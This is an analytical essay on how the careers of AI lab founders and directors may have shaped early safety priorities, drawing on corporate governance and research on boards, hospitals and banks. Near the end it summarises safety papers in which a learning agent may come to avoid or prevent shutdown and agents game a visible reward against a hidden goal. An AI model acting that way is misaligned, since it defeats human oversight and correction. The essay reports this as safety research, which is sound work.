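# How the Professional Backgrounds of AI Lab Founders and Boards Shaped Early Safety Priorities

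## Who governs an AI lab, and what their backgrounds might explain

A few companies, usually called AI labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their founders and directors came from machine-learning research, software engineering, venture capital, government, and the study of AI risk. The mix of these backgrounds at a lab is its professional composition. One would expect this mix to affect which dangers a lab worked on first, how much it told the public, and how its leaders behaved when safety and business conflicted. Showing that it did is harder, because labs that differ in composition also differ in who owns them, how much money they need, and when they began.

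Google formed Google DeepMind, its AI division, in 2023 by merging its in-house group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and now operates through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Elon Musk launched xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, has owned it since February 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run an AI research laboratory since 2013. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was founded in 2023. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) traces it to Liang Wenfeng, who funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

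### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. Directors owe the shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty. Start-ups give their investors more power. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that a venture capital firm usually invests in exchange for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra privileges. Investors who control the board can hire and fire senior managers, approve pay and budgets, and influence whether the company is sold.

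A founder's power rests on votes more than on a job title. Liang holds about 67% of DeepSeek after a funding round of at least 100 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The round's 31 outside backers, including Tencent, own stakes in a partnership managed by a firm that is 99% Liang's, so they share in the gains but he makes the decisions. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he was also the largest backer of DeepSeek's first outside round in June, contributing some 20 billion of about 50 billion yuan. Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace any director who objects, so the directors' backgrounds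 cannot explain much at these labs, though the founder's might. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own, and its leaders answer to Google's management.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good. It repeats this aim in its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale.

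The duty is hard to enforce. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over the balance, even if the company harms other people. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its November listing, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the report can stay private unless the company's charter or bylaws require publication.

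A Delaware court ruling in July 2026 shows how much room this leaves. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash and gave two lenders the option to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Their combined stake could rise from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched properly for better terms. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation and dismissed the suit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes that the judge left open whether a milder form of scrutiny might apply. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, cautions that directors still need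 a clear record that they considered the other interests.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says that being a public benefit corporation requires the company to advance its mission, but "permits" would be more accurate. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who take groups other than shareholders into account. On either view, the law leaves most of the decision to the directors' judgment, which is the best reason to think it matters who they are.

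A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, held 26% of the operating company after a reorganisation in October 2025, but it appoints all of that company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the reorganisation, the nonprofit also kept the power to halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all in such safety decisions. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, as *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out. A director with this conflict of interest can still count as independent, because the term means only that the company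 does not employ them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share that elects a majority of the company's board. It is a purpose trust, which serves a declared aim and has no named beneficiaries. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, another single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors. Public investors split the other 49.9% however many shares they buy, and the shares for strategic partners such as Amazon and Google carry no vote. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors in the trust's seats and three in the others, with the chief executive breaking ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in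 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Suppliers and employees can have power over an AI lab without a board seat or a vote. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's operating company after the reorganisation and could appoint none of its directors, but OpenAI could not easily replace Microsoft's money and computing capacity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls suppliers and employees "superstakeholders" when they also have a large stake in future profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, by Fan and Nguyen's account, and he returned within days. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that so few people can improve a leading model that they have more power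 to shape it than executives do, though the writer concedes that executives control the budgets. If the argument holds despite that concession, the occupations of founders and directors are the wrong thing to measure.

### Occupations and the rule for assigning them

Seven groups cover most founders, directors and trustees.

| Group | Main earlier work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Designing and studying systems that learn from data | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI co-founder |
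| Engineer | Building software, hardware or infrastructure | Greg Brockman, OpenAI co-founder, earlier at the payments company Stripe |
| Entrepreneur or investor | Starting companies or financing them | Reed Hastings, Anthropic director and Netflix co-founder |
| Corporate executive | Managing an established organisation, charities included | Vas Narasimhan, Anthropic director and head of the drug maker Novartis |
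| Policy or security official | Government, armed forces or public-policy institutes | Paul Nakasone, OpenAI director and retired US general |
| Ethicist or social scientist | Academic work on ethics, society or the economy | Ben Bernanke, Anthropic trustee and economist; also an official, as former head of the Federal Reserve |
| Safety specialist | Research or policy on the risks of advanced AI | Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director |

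Each person is coded by their main work before taking the role. Degrees, opinions and later jobs do not count. People with more than one substantial career get more than one entry, and those who fit no group, such as the physicist and Anthropic trustee Christopher Stubbs, are coded as "other".

Listing a person under more than one background guards against choosing only the label that fits an argument. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) introduces Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, as a former Trump White House official, but he had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, it said he had led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems act as people intend), founded a research nonprofit and then tested models for the US government. A single label would omit most of this experience,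 though using several means a board can have more entries than members.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is harder to classify. He was a technology journalist, at Bloomberg among other places, until he joined OpenAI in 2016, where he became policy director. His background is therefore classed as "other" for his role at OpenAI, but as policy, with journalism second, for his role as a co-founder of Anthropic. It could arguably also be classed as safety, since part of his policy work concerned the misuse of language models, but the stricter reading leaves that out. Anthropic had seven founders, so counting him as a safety specialist would raise the share of safety specialists by 14 percentage points.

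Altman is classified only as an entrepreneur or investor, because he had co-founded a start-up, Loopt, and was running Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. In February of that year he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but the classification is based on occupation, not belief. If a coder classified him as a safety specialist because of that post, the finding that safety specialists worry about losing control of AI would be true by definition.

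Effective altruism needs its own column for a similar reason. Members of this movement use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many work on global poverty, and many see advanced AI as a leading danger. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes Anthropic's five initial trustees as largely aligned with the movement, though their jobs had little in common. They ran a defence and policy institute, two global health and development charities, an alignment research centre and an effective altruist organisation. Counting the movement as a profession would hide the differences between their jobs, while leaving it out would credit their occupations with an effect that may come from a shared outlook or from knowing one another. Affiliation is also harder to establish than employment, because the movement has no formal membership and some people close to it reject the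 label.

### What the backgrounds might explain

The dangers fall into three classes. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that, told to make paperclips, converts everything within reach into paperclips. Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Present harms, such as bias, breaches of privacy and injury to vulnerable users, already occur in deployed systems. The same technique can serve several purposes. Training models on human ratings, a method Christiano helped develop, began as research on control and later made chatbots less offensive. Classifying a lab's early work therefore requires looking at the reasons its leaders gave and the people they hired, as well as the technique.

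If the backgrounds of the people who govern a lab affect its first safety priorities, labs with safety specialists among their founders should have started working on loss-of-control risk before they had a product or a regulator to worry about. Labs founded by entrepreneurs and executives should have started safety work later, beginning with complaints from users and customers. If backgrounds have no effect, labs of the same age with similar products should have had the same first priorities, whoever founded them.

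Labs disclose safety information mainly through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a report published with a model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. If the makeup of a lab's founders and board affects disclosure, there should be a lasting gap between labs that face the same laws and customers. Otherwise, disclosure should follow outside pressure, and the gap should close once a law or a share listing forces every lab to publish. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing, but securities law requires any company selling shares to the public to disclose its material risks, so the warning is poor evidence about Anthropic's founders.

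A crisis here means an open conflict between a lab's safety commitments and its commercial interests that someone has to resolve. If a board's composition matters, boards with similar powers but different members should differ in whether they use those powers in a crisis, how they explain their decisions, and whether those decisions last. If composition doesn't matter, the side with the money, the votes and the hard-to-replace staff should win regardless of who sits on the board.

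### Why six labs cannot settle it

Suppose that three of the six labs had a safety specialist among their founders, and that exactly those three worked first on loss-of-control risk. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so this perfect match would occur by chance one time in 20. Seven occupational groups and three outcomes make 21 possible pairings. If every group and every outcome split the labs three and three, chance alone would produce about one perfect match. The labs are also not independent, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

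Studying more labs would not solve a deeper problem, which is that people are not randomly assigned to them. The Brookings essay notes that some people who left OpenAI to start new companies said they wanted to build AI on different values about safety. Their concern came first and led to both the companies and their priorities. Because of this selection effect, founders' occupations may predict a lab's behaviour without causing it. A lab's troubles can also influence who joins its board. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation amid an uproar over safety, six weeks before a deadline for adding a director who would not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the timing as public relations. Whatever the motive, his arrival cannot explain anything OpenAI did earlier.

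A third factor may also influence both who governs a lab and how the lab acts, a problem known as confounding. DeepSeek and Anthropic differ in their founders' professions, but also in country, funding and how much voting control their founders hold. DeepMind's founders started in 2010 with few rivals and no chatbot to sell, while Musk started xAI in 2023, when labs were already racing each other. Any of these factors could account for a difference in safety work.

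A change of board inside one company removes some of these rivals, because the lab keeps its history, its legal home, its products and most of its staff. After November 2023 OpenAI replaced directors with a focus on AI safety by people mostly from high government office and the technology industry, in the description of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The comparison improves further if one subtracts what happened at other labs over the same months:

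effect of the change ≈ (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (other labs after − other labs before)

If every lab published more in 2024 because governments asked for it, the subtraction removes that effect, but it can't remove the effects of other changes that happened only at OpenAI. The crisis in which the board turned over also showed the directors how much power Microsoft and the staff had, and the company's need for capital kept growing afterwards. Timing provides another check, because any shift in conduct that the new directors caused should begin after they arrive. A trend already under way before then counts against them as the cause.

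## Studies of directors in other industries and surveys of AI experts

Six AI labs are too few for a statistical test of whether leaders' backgrounds affect decisions about risk, but researchers have studied the question in hospitals, banks and medical companies, which number in the thousands. Surveys of AI experts test whether people from different fields worry about different dangers, which would be one way for backgrounds to affect decisions.

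### How a career could affect a decision

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict an organisation's choices and performance. According to upper echelons theory, as this became known, executives cannot take in everything about a complicated situation, so their experience and values affect where they look, what they notice, and how they interpret it. For example, a former engineer might see a design flaw in an accident report, while a former lawyer reading the same report might see a possible lawsuit.

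Researchers can rarely observe what executives notice, so they use age, education and career as stand-ins. These measures are rough, since two people with the same career can hold opposite views. Hambrick wrote in *Upper Echelons Theory* (The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, 2016) that dozens of studies had confirmed the theory's basic logic, though he was judging his own work.

In 1987 Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added a condition, managerial discretion, which is how much freedom executives have to act. Powerful outsiders will tolerate only some decisions, and an executive with few options will act much like anyone else in the job. If a safety specialist on the board of a founder-controlled AI lab changed nothing, that would be weak evidence about what such directors do where they have real power.

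Founders have the most freedom at the start, and a second theory, imprinting, explains why their early choices might last. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik refined the idea in a 2013 review. They defined imprinting as a process in which an organisation takes on features that match its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them even after the surroundings change. On this view, a lab that set up its first safety team before it had customers might still treat safety as research long after it had a product to sell.

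### How long founders' plans last

The best evidence on imprinting in technology companies comes from a Stanford project that began in the 1990s. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) studied 100 young firms in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked the founders what employment model they had originally intended. Most answers fell into a few types. Founders with a "star" model wanted to recruit exceptional people for their long-term potential and trust their professional standards. "Engineering" founders wanted to attract skilled people with interesting work and rely on their peers to oversee them. "Commitment" founders wanted staff to feel they belonged to a family, and "factory" founders offered pay for work and little else.

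The founders' earlier careers seem to have influenced the choice. Of the 15 medical firms, 80% began with the star model, compared with about 17% of the others. Baron and colleagues note that the star model resembles academic employment and that many founders of medical firms came from universities. But a medical start-up needs first-rate scientists whoever founds it, so the industry could explain the pattern just as well.

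The models also affected how soon firms granted stock options. In a sample of 69 firms, the estimated odds of granting them within two years were about 49 times as high for star firms as for factory firms, though the sample was so small that the plausible range runs from about 2 to about 1,000. Growth had a broader influence. Over the firms' whole histories, having more employees sped up the adoption of 18 of the 25 personnel practices the researchers tracked, whatever the founder's model.

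Ten years after the first paper, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the founder's model with that of the chief executive at the time of the interviews. The two matched in 94 of 156 firms, or 60%. That figure overstates how often founders' models lasted, because in 48 of those 94 firms neither model fitted a recognised type. Among the 86 firms whose founder's model did fit one, the chief executive shared it in 46, or 53%. None of the firms was more than ten years old when it entered the study, so a founder's model had roughly an even chance of surviving the firm's first decade.

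Firms kept their original model more often when they promoted a chief executive from within. In the paper's data, 42 of the 60 firms that had hired an outsider as chief executive had also changed their model, compared with 33 of the other 96. These counts don't establish whether the hire or the change came first, and a board may bring in an outsider because it already wants a different kind of company.

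Hannan and colleagues found that changing the model tripled a firm's rate of failure, while hiring an outside chief executive had no appreciable effect of its own. They followed 154 firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Staff departures may be part of the reason, because Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) had found in *Labor Pains* that changes of model increased turnover. Some of the firms that changed models may also have been in trouble already. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) reported that start-ups sometimes switched to stricter models under pressure from investors when money was short. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for revenue and venture funding, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

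These papers are about employment, and founders' views on managing staff may last for a longer or shorter time than their views on safety. *Founding the Future* deals more directly with professional backgrounds. It traces management teams from founding to stock-market listing and shows that the founders' own specialisms predict the backgrounds of later managers. Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding the kinds of expertise they lacked. If AI labs develop in the same way, a lab that begins without a safety specialist will find it harder to recruit senior ones later.

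### Hospitals run by doctors

People have long disagreed about whether a doctor or a professional manager should run a hospital, a choice that resembles the one between a safety specialist and an executive at an AI lab. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, took the 100 highest-scoring American hospitals in each of three fields, including cancer, from the 2009 *US News* rankings and checked whether each chief executive had trained in medicine. Having a physician in charge was associated with a score 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among the cancer hospitals, physicians ran 33 of the top 50 and 18 of the next 50.

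Goodall warned that the cause could run the other way, because top hospitals may seek out doctors as leaders. The scores may also be biased, since part of each came from a survey of physicians, who may think better of hospitals run by a fellow physician. Scores of physician-led cancer hospitals were about four times as spread out as those of the others, which suggests that a group of elite institutions accounts for much of the average gap. The link still held when she used rank order instead of scores.

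Later work using the same rankings supports this finding. In *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors*, which uses the 2022–2023 edition, physicians led 118 of 546 institutions, and these institutions had 1.59 times the odds of a higher ranking. Most of the difference came from the top quarter of the table. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, a review of earlier research, reports that all but one of the quality-of-care studies it covers favoured having clinicians in leadership roles. It adds that doctors without management training may handle money less well than managers do.

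The pattern is weaker outside elite hospitals. In *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals*, See, Shreve and colleagues (2022) began with 6,162 hospitals, 383 of them led by physicians, and used two independent ratings that each covered about 1,800. Physician-led hospitals had 1.70 times the odds of a better rating for patients' willingness to recommend them. But 24% of physician-led hospitals belonged to the national council of teaching hospitals, compared with 5% of the rest. Adjusting for teaching status, ownership, size and region lowered the ratio to 1.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.93, which just includes 1 (no difference). For safety grades, the adjusted ratios were 1.03 in spring and 1.23 in autumn, and chance could explain both.

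See and colleagues therefore did not rule out a moderate benefit, but they showed how much of a leader's apparent effect can come from the kind of organisation that picks such leaders.

Chile provided a better test, because its public hospitals adopted a new way of choosing chief executives at different times. In 2004, the year before the first hospital adopted it, 99% of the chief executives were doctors. The new system opened the job to competition and raised pay by about 25%. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) compared hospitals that had adopted it with hospitals that had not yet. In the three years after adoption, the death rate fell by about 8%, from an average of 2.6% of patients, or about two fewer deaths for every 1,000 people admitted.

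Muñoz and Otero checked several other explanations. Hospitals were not admitting healthier patients, and neither changing the chief executive nor reappointing the same person under the new rules reduced deaths by itself. The reform mainly replaced doctors who had no management training, and the improvement came mostly from hospitals whose new leaders had studied management. Doctors with management training did as well as other trained managers. Muñoz and Otero add that the training may not have been the cause, since better managers may be more likely to study management.

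Unlike Goodall's rankings, the Chilean results suggest that knowing the subject is not enough to run a safe organisation. They also concern hospital chief executives, who manage every day, while most AI lab directors meet a few times a year and depend on what managers tell them.

### Directors and dangerous products

Product recalls are closer to the decisions an AI lab's board has to make. The company has found a defect that could kill people, withdrawing the product will cost money, and the directors can press for speed or accept delay. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) analysed 4,271 recalls of medical products between 2002 and 2013. They tested whether each company's own recalls changed after women joined its board, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies.

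Boards with women recalled the most dangerous products 28 days sooner than all-male boards, according to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. This was a 35% reduction, which implies that all-male boards took about 80 days. Companies with female directors were also less likely to hide minor defects from regulators when they could have done so.

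*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies made serious recalls sooner only when their boards had at least two women. This may be because a lone director finds it hard to press an unpopular point, or because boards that appoint a second woman differ in other ways. If the first explanation is right, the number of safety specialists on an AI lab's board would matter, not just whether it has any.

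A company that was becoming more careful for another reason might both appoint women and recall products sooner. The study supports the general claim that a board's makeup can affect safety decisions, but it examined directors' gender and gives no estimate for the effect of their occupation.

Results about gender differ between industries. Some executives at German banks must retire at a fixed age, which lets researchers study leadership changes that were not a response to the bank's performance. After such retirements, banks took more risk if their executive teams became younger or included a larger share of women, and less if the teams gained people with doctorates. Women on boards and in executive teams therefore have no consistent effect on how cautious organisations are, and there is no reason to expect one from researchers or investors either.

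### When experts took more risk

Expertise does not necessarily make directors careful, and banking provides the clearest example. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse once it came. The findings contradict the assumption behind appointing more directors who knew finance, which seemed the obvious remedy after the crisis, when many people blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were doing.

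An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), measured losses by share returns and by the banks' market value relative to their assets. The link between directors' financial expertise and losses was stronger at larger banks. Minton and colleagues read the results as consistent with expert directors supporting more risk. Those directors may have understood the risks and reasonably judged them worthwhile for shareholders, even though the strategy turned out badly. It is also possible that banks first decided to take more risk and then recruited directors who understood it.

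Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found a similar pattern in 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suggest that the reason is overconfidence among entrepreneurs on these boards, though this remains a guess. These were small regional banks, so the result does not depend on Wall Street's pay or culture.

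Machine-learning expertise on an AI lab's board could work in the same way. Directors who understand the technology can ask better questions about a model, but they can also become more confident in approving its release. A safety specialist is more like a bank's risk officer than a trader. The banking studies did not separate those two kinds of expertise, and treating "technical expertise" as one category would repeat that mistake for AI labs.

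The biggest obstacle to applying any of these studies to AI labs is measurement. Hospitals count deaths, medical companies record the dates of recalls, and banks report losses. Loss of control over AI has not happened on a large scale, so nobody can compare boards by how often they prevented it. Researchers can only compare what labs say and do beforehand, and a lab can publish a great deal about safety without being safer. The direction of the effect may also differ at AI labs, but the studies are still evidence that a specialism affects risk in ways people would not guess from its name.

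### Which experts worry about losing control

If careers filter what people notice, occupation should predict which AI dangers a person takes seriously. The largest survey can test this only in part, because all its respondents were AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at leading AI venues, and about 15% of those invited took part. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. The median answer to the general version of the question was 5%.

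Another version of the question was about extinction caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. This was higher than the median for the broader question, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The answers therefore depend heavily on wording and should not be read as careful estimates. Most respondents were also concerned about nearer problems. Some 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Machine-learning researchers evidently disagree about which risk should come first.

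Severin Field looked for the reasons behind such disagreements in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field found two clusters of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

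Field's result suggests that familiarity with the safety literature matters more than a job title, but reading the literature might not change a sceptic's mind. People who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about it, which is the same selection effect as before, and a sample of 111 people is too small to separate these explanations.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap may reflect the movement's outlook as much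 as knowledge of AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a smaller project the institute published in 2024, had 11 people concerned about AI debate 11 sceptics. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The medians for very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so much of the dispute was about how soon things might go wrong. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how views differ between professions.

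Experts and superforecasters sometimes give similar forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The participants were different people from those in 2022, but their answers make it harder to argue that specialists fear AI more only because they expect it to advance sooner.

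Working at a lab may matter more than professional training. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such a company, and employees also see its unreleased work. The survey covered expected abilities, so it does not show that staff worry more about losing control of AI.

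### A shared outlook among safety specialists

Unlike doctors and accountants, safety specialists have no licensing body or standard training. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined what holds the field together. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. The paper describes a community that grew with support from effective altruist donors and spread its ideas through online forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers.

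Their account makes a count of safety specialists on boards harder to interpret. Two directors with this background may have read the same forums, taken grants from the same donors and learned the same arguments, so their judgments may not be independent. A board could also have a safety specialist from aviation or medicine, whose idea of a safe system would come from past accidents. A shared outlook is not evidence of error, however. Climate scientists also share methods, journals and funders, but this does not determine the quality of their arguments.

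Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle*, also from 2024. They trace the pursuit of human-level AI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who fear superintelligent AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible belong to the same tradition, and both draw attention away from the workers and minorities whom existing systems harm. They would prefer engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which others can test.

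If Gebru and Torres are right, having a safety specialist among a lab's founders is not evidence of restraint, because the same beliefs led the founders to build the technology. Anthropic fits that description better than most labs, since it was founded partly because of concern about losing control of AI. The historical argument is weaker. In 2023, when Torres was already making the case in public, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that the acronym TESCREAL groups together movements with very different politics and ignores left-wing supporters of new technology. A belief's origins also don't determine whether it is true, and many researchers who worry about losing control of AI have no connection with any of these movements.

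The claim about distraction is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about the immediate harms. However, members of the public can easily worry about both, whereas a lab that assigns a researcher to loss of control cannot assign the same person to bias. Whether safety-minded founders neglect present harms depends on how they divide their staff and budgets, which an opinion survey cannot measure.

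## The founding teams and what they worked on first

A lab's founding announcement, first papers and early hires show how it divided its attention more directly than an opinion survey does. All six labs put most of their early effort into making AI more capable, but they differed in which dangers they studied and how soon they began studying them.

### DeepMind in 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis had designed commercial video games as a teenager, run his own games studio and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Suleyman had helped to start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, worked on human-rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that mediated disputes. Legg came from the theory of machine intelligence. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he set out a definition of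 intelligence that could apply to any machine, which he had developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. By this definition, an agent is intelligent if it does well across a great many environments, whatever the reward is for. The formula doesn't require the agent's goals to be good for people. In his closing chapter, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power and that people should prepare for it. In a 2011 interview, he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this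 century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Some of DeepMind's first investors shared the worry. Peter Thiel, whose venture firm Founders Fund invested in the company, had also given money to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Another investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also donated to research on those dangers.

Even so, the lab became known for programs that learned to play Atari games, and its first well-known technical safety papers appeared only in 2016, two years after Google bought it. In one of them, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University imagined a robot that gets a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching them from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. This reduces the robot's reward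 for working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended. A more capable machine might learn to prevent the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some common learning methods already avoid this effect and that others need only a small change.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Legg co-wrote, turned this problem and seven others into small computer games. In some of the games, the agent receives one reward while the researchers score it on a hidden measure of what they want. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed these games. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle the difference between the reward and the hidden measure.

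### OpenAI in 2015

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 and named 19 people (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The initial team was nine researchers and engineers, including Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. The five advisers were the machine-learning researchers Pieter Abbeel, Yoshua Bengio and Sergey Levine, the computing pioneer Alan Kay, and Vishal Sikka, who ran the software company Infosys. Six people and three organisations, including Infosys, committed a total of $1 billion. The six people were Altman, Musk, Brockman and the investors Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston.

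Nobody on the list was a safety specialist or had worked mainly in government, ethics or social science. Bengio later became a prominent voice on AI risk, but in 2015 he was known for his work on neural networks.

The announcement contained one direct reference to danger, a remark that human-level AI could do great damage to society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both accidents and misuse, but the announcement set out no research on either. It originally also expressed the hope that AI would be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) included those words in a copy posted the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them the next day. The version now on OpenAI's website still has the 2015 date but omits "safely". The change is small and may be only a grammatical edit,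 but it is a reason to check founding statements against copies from the time.

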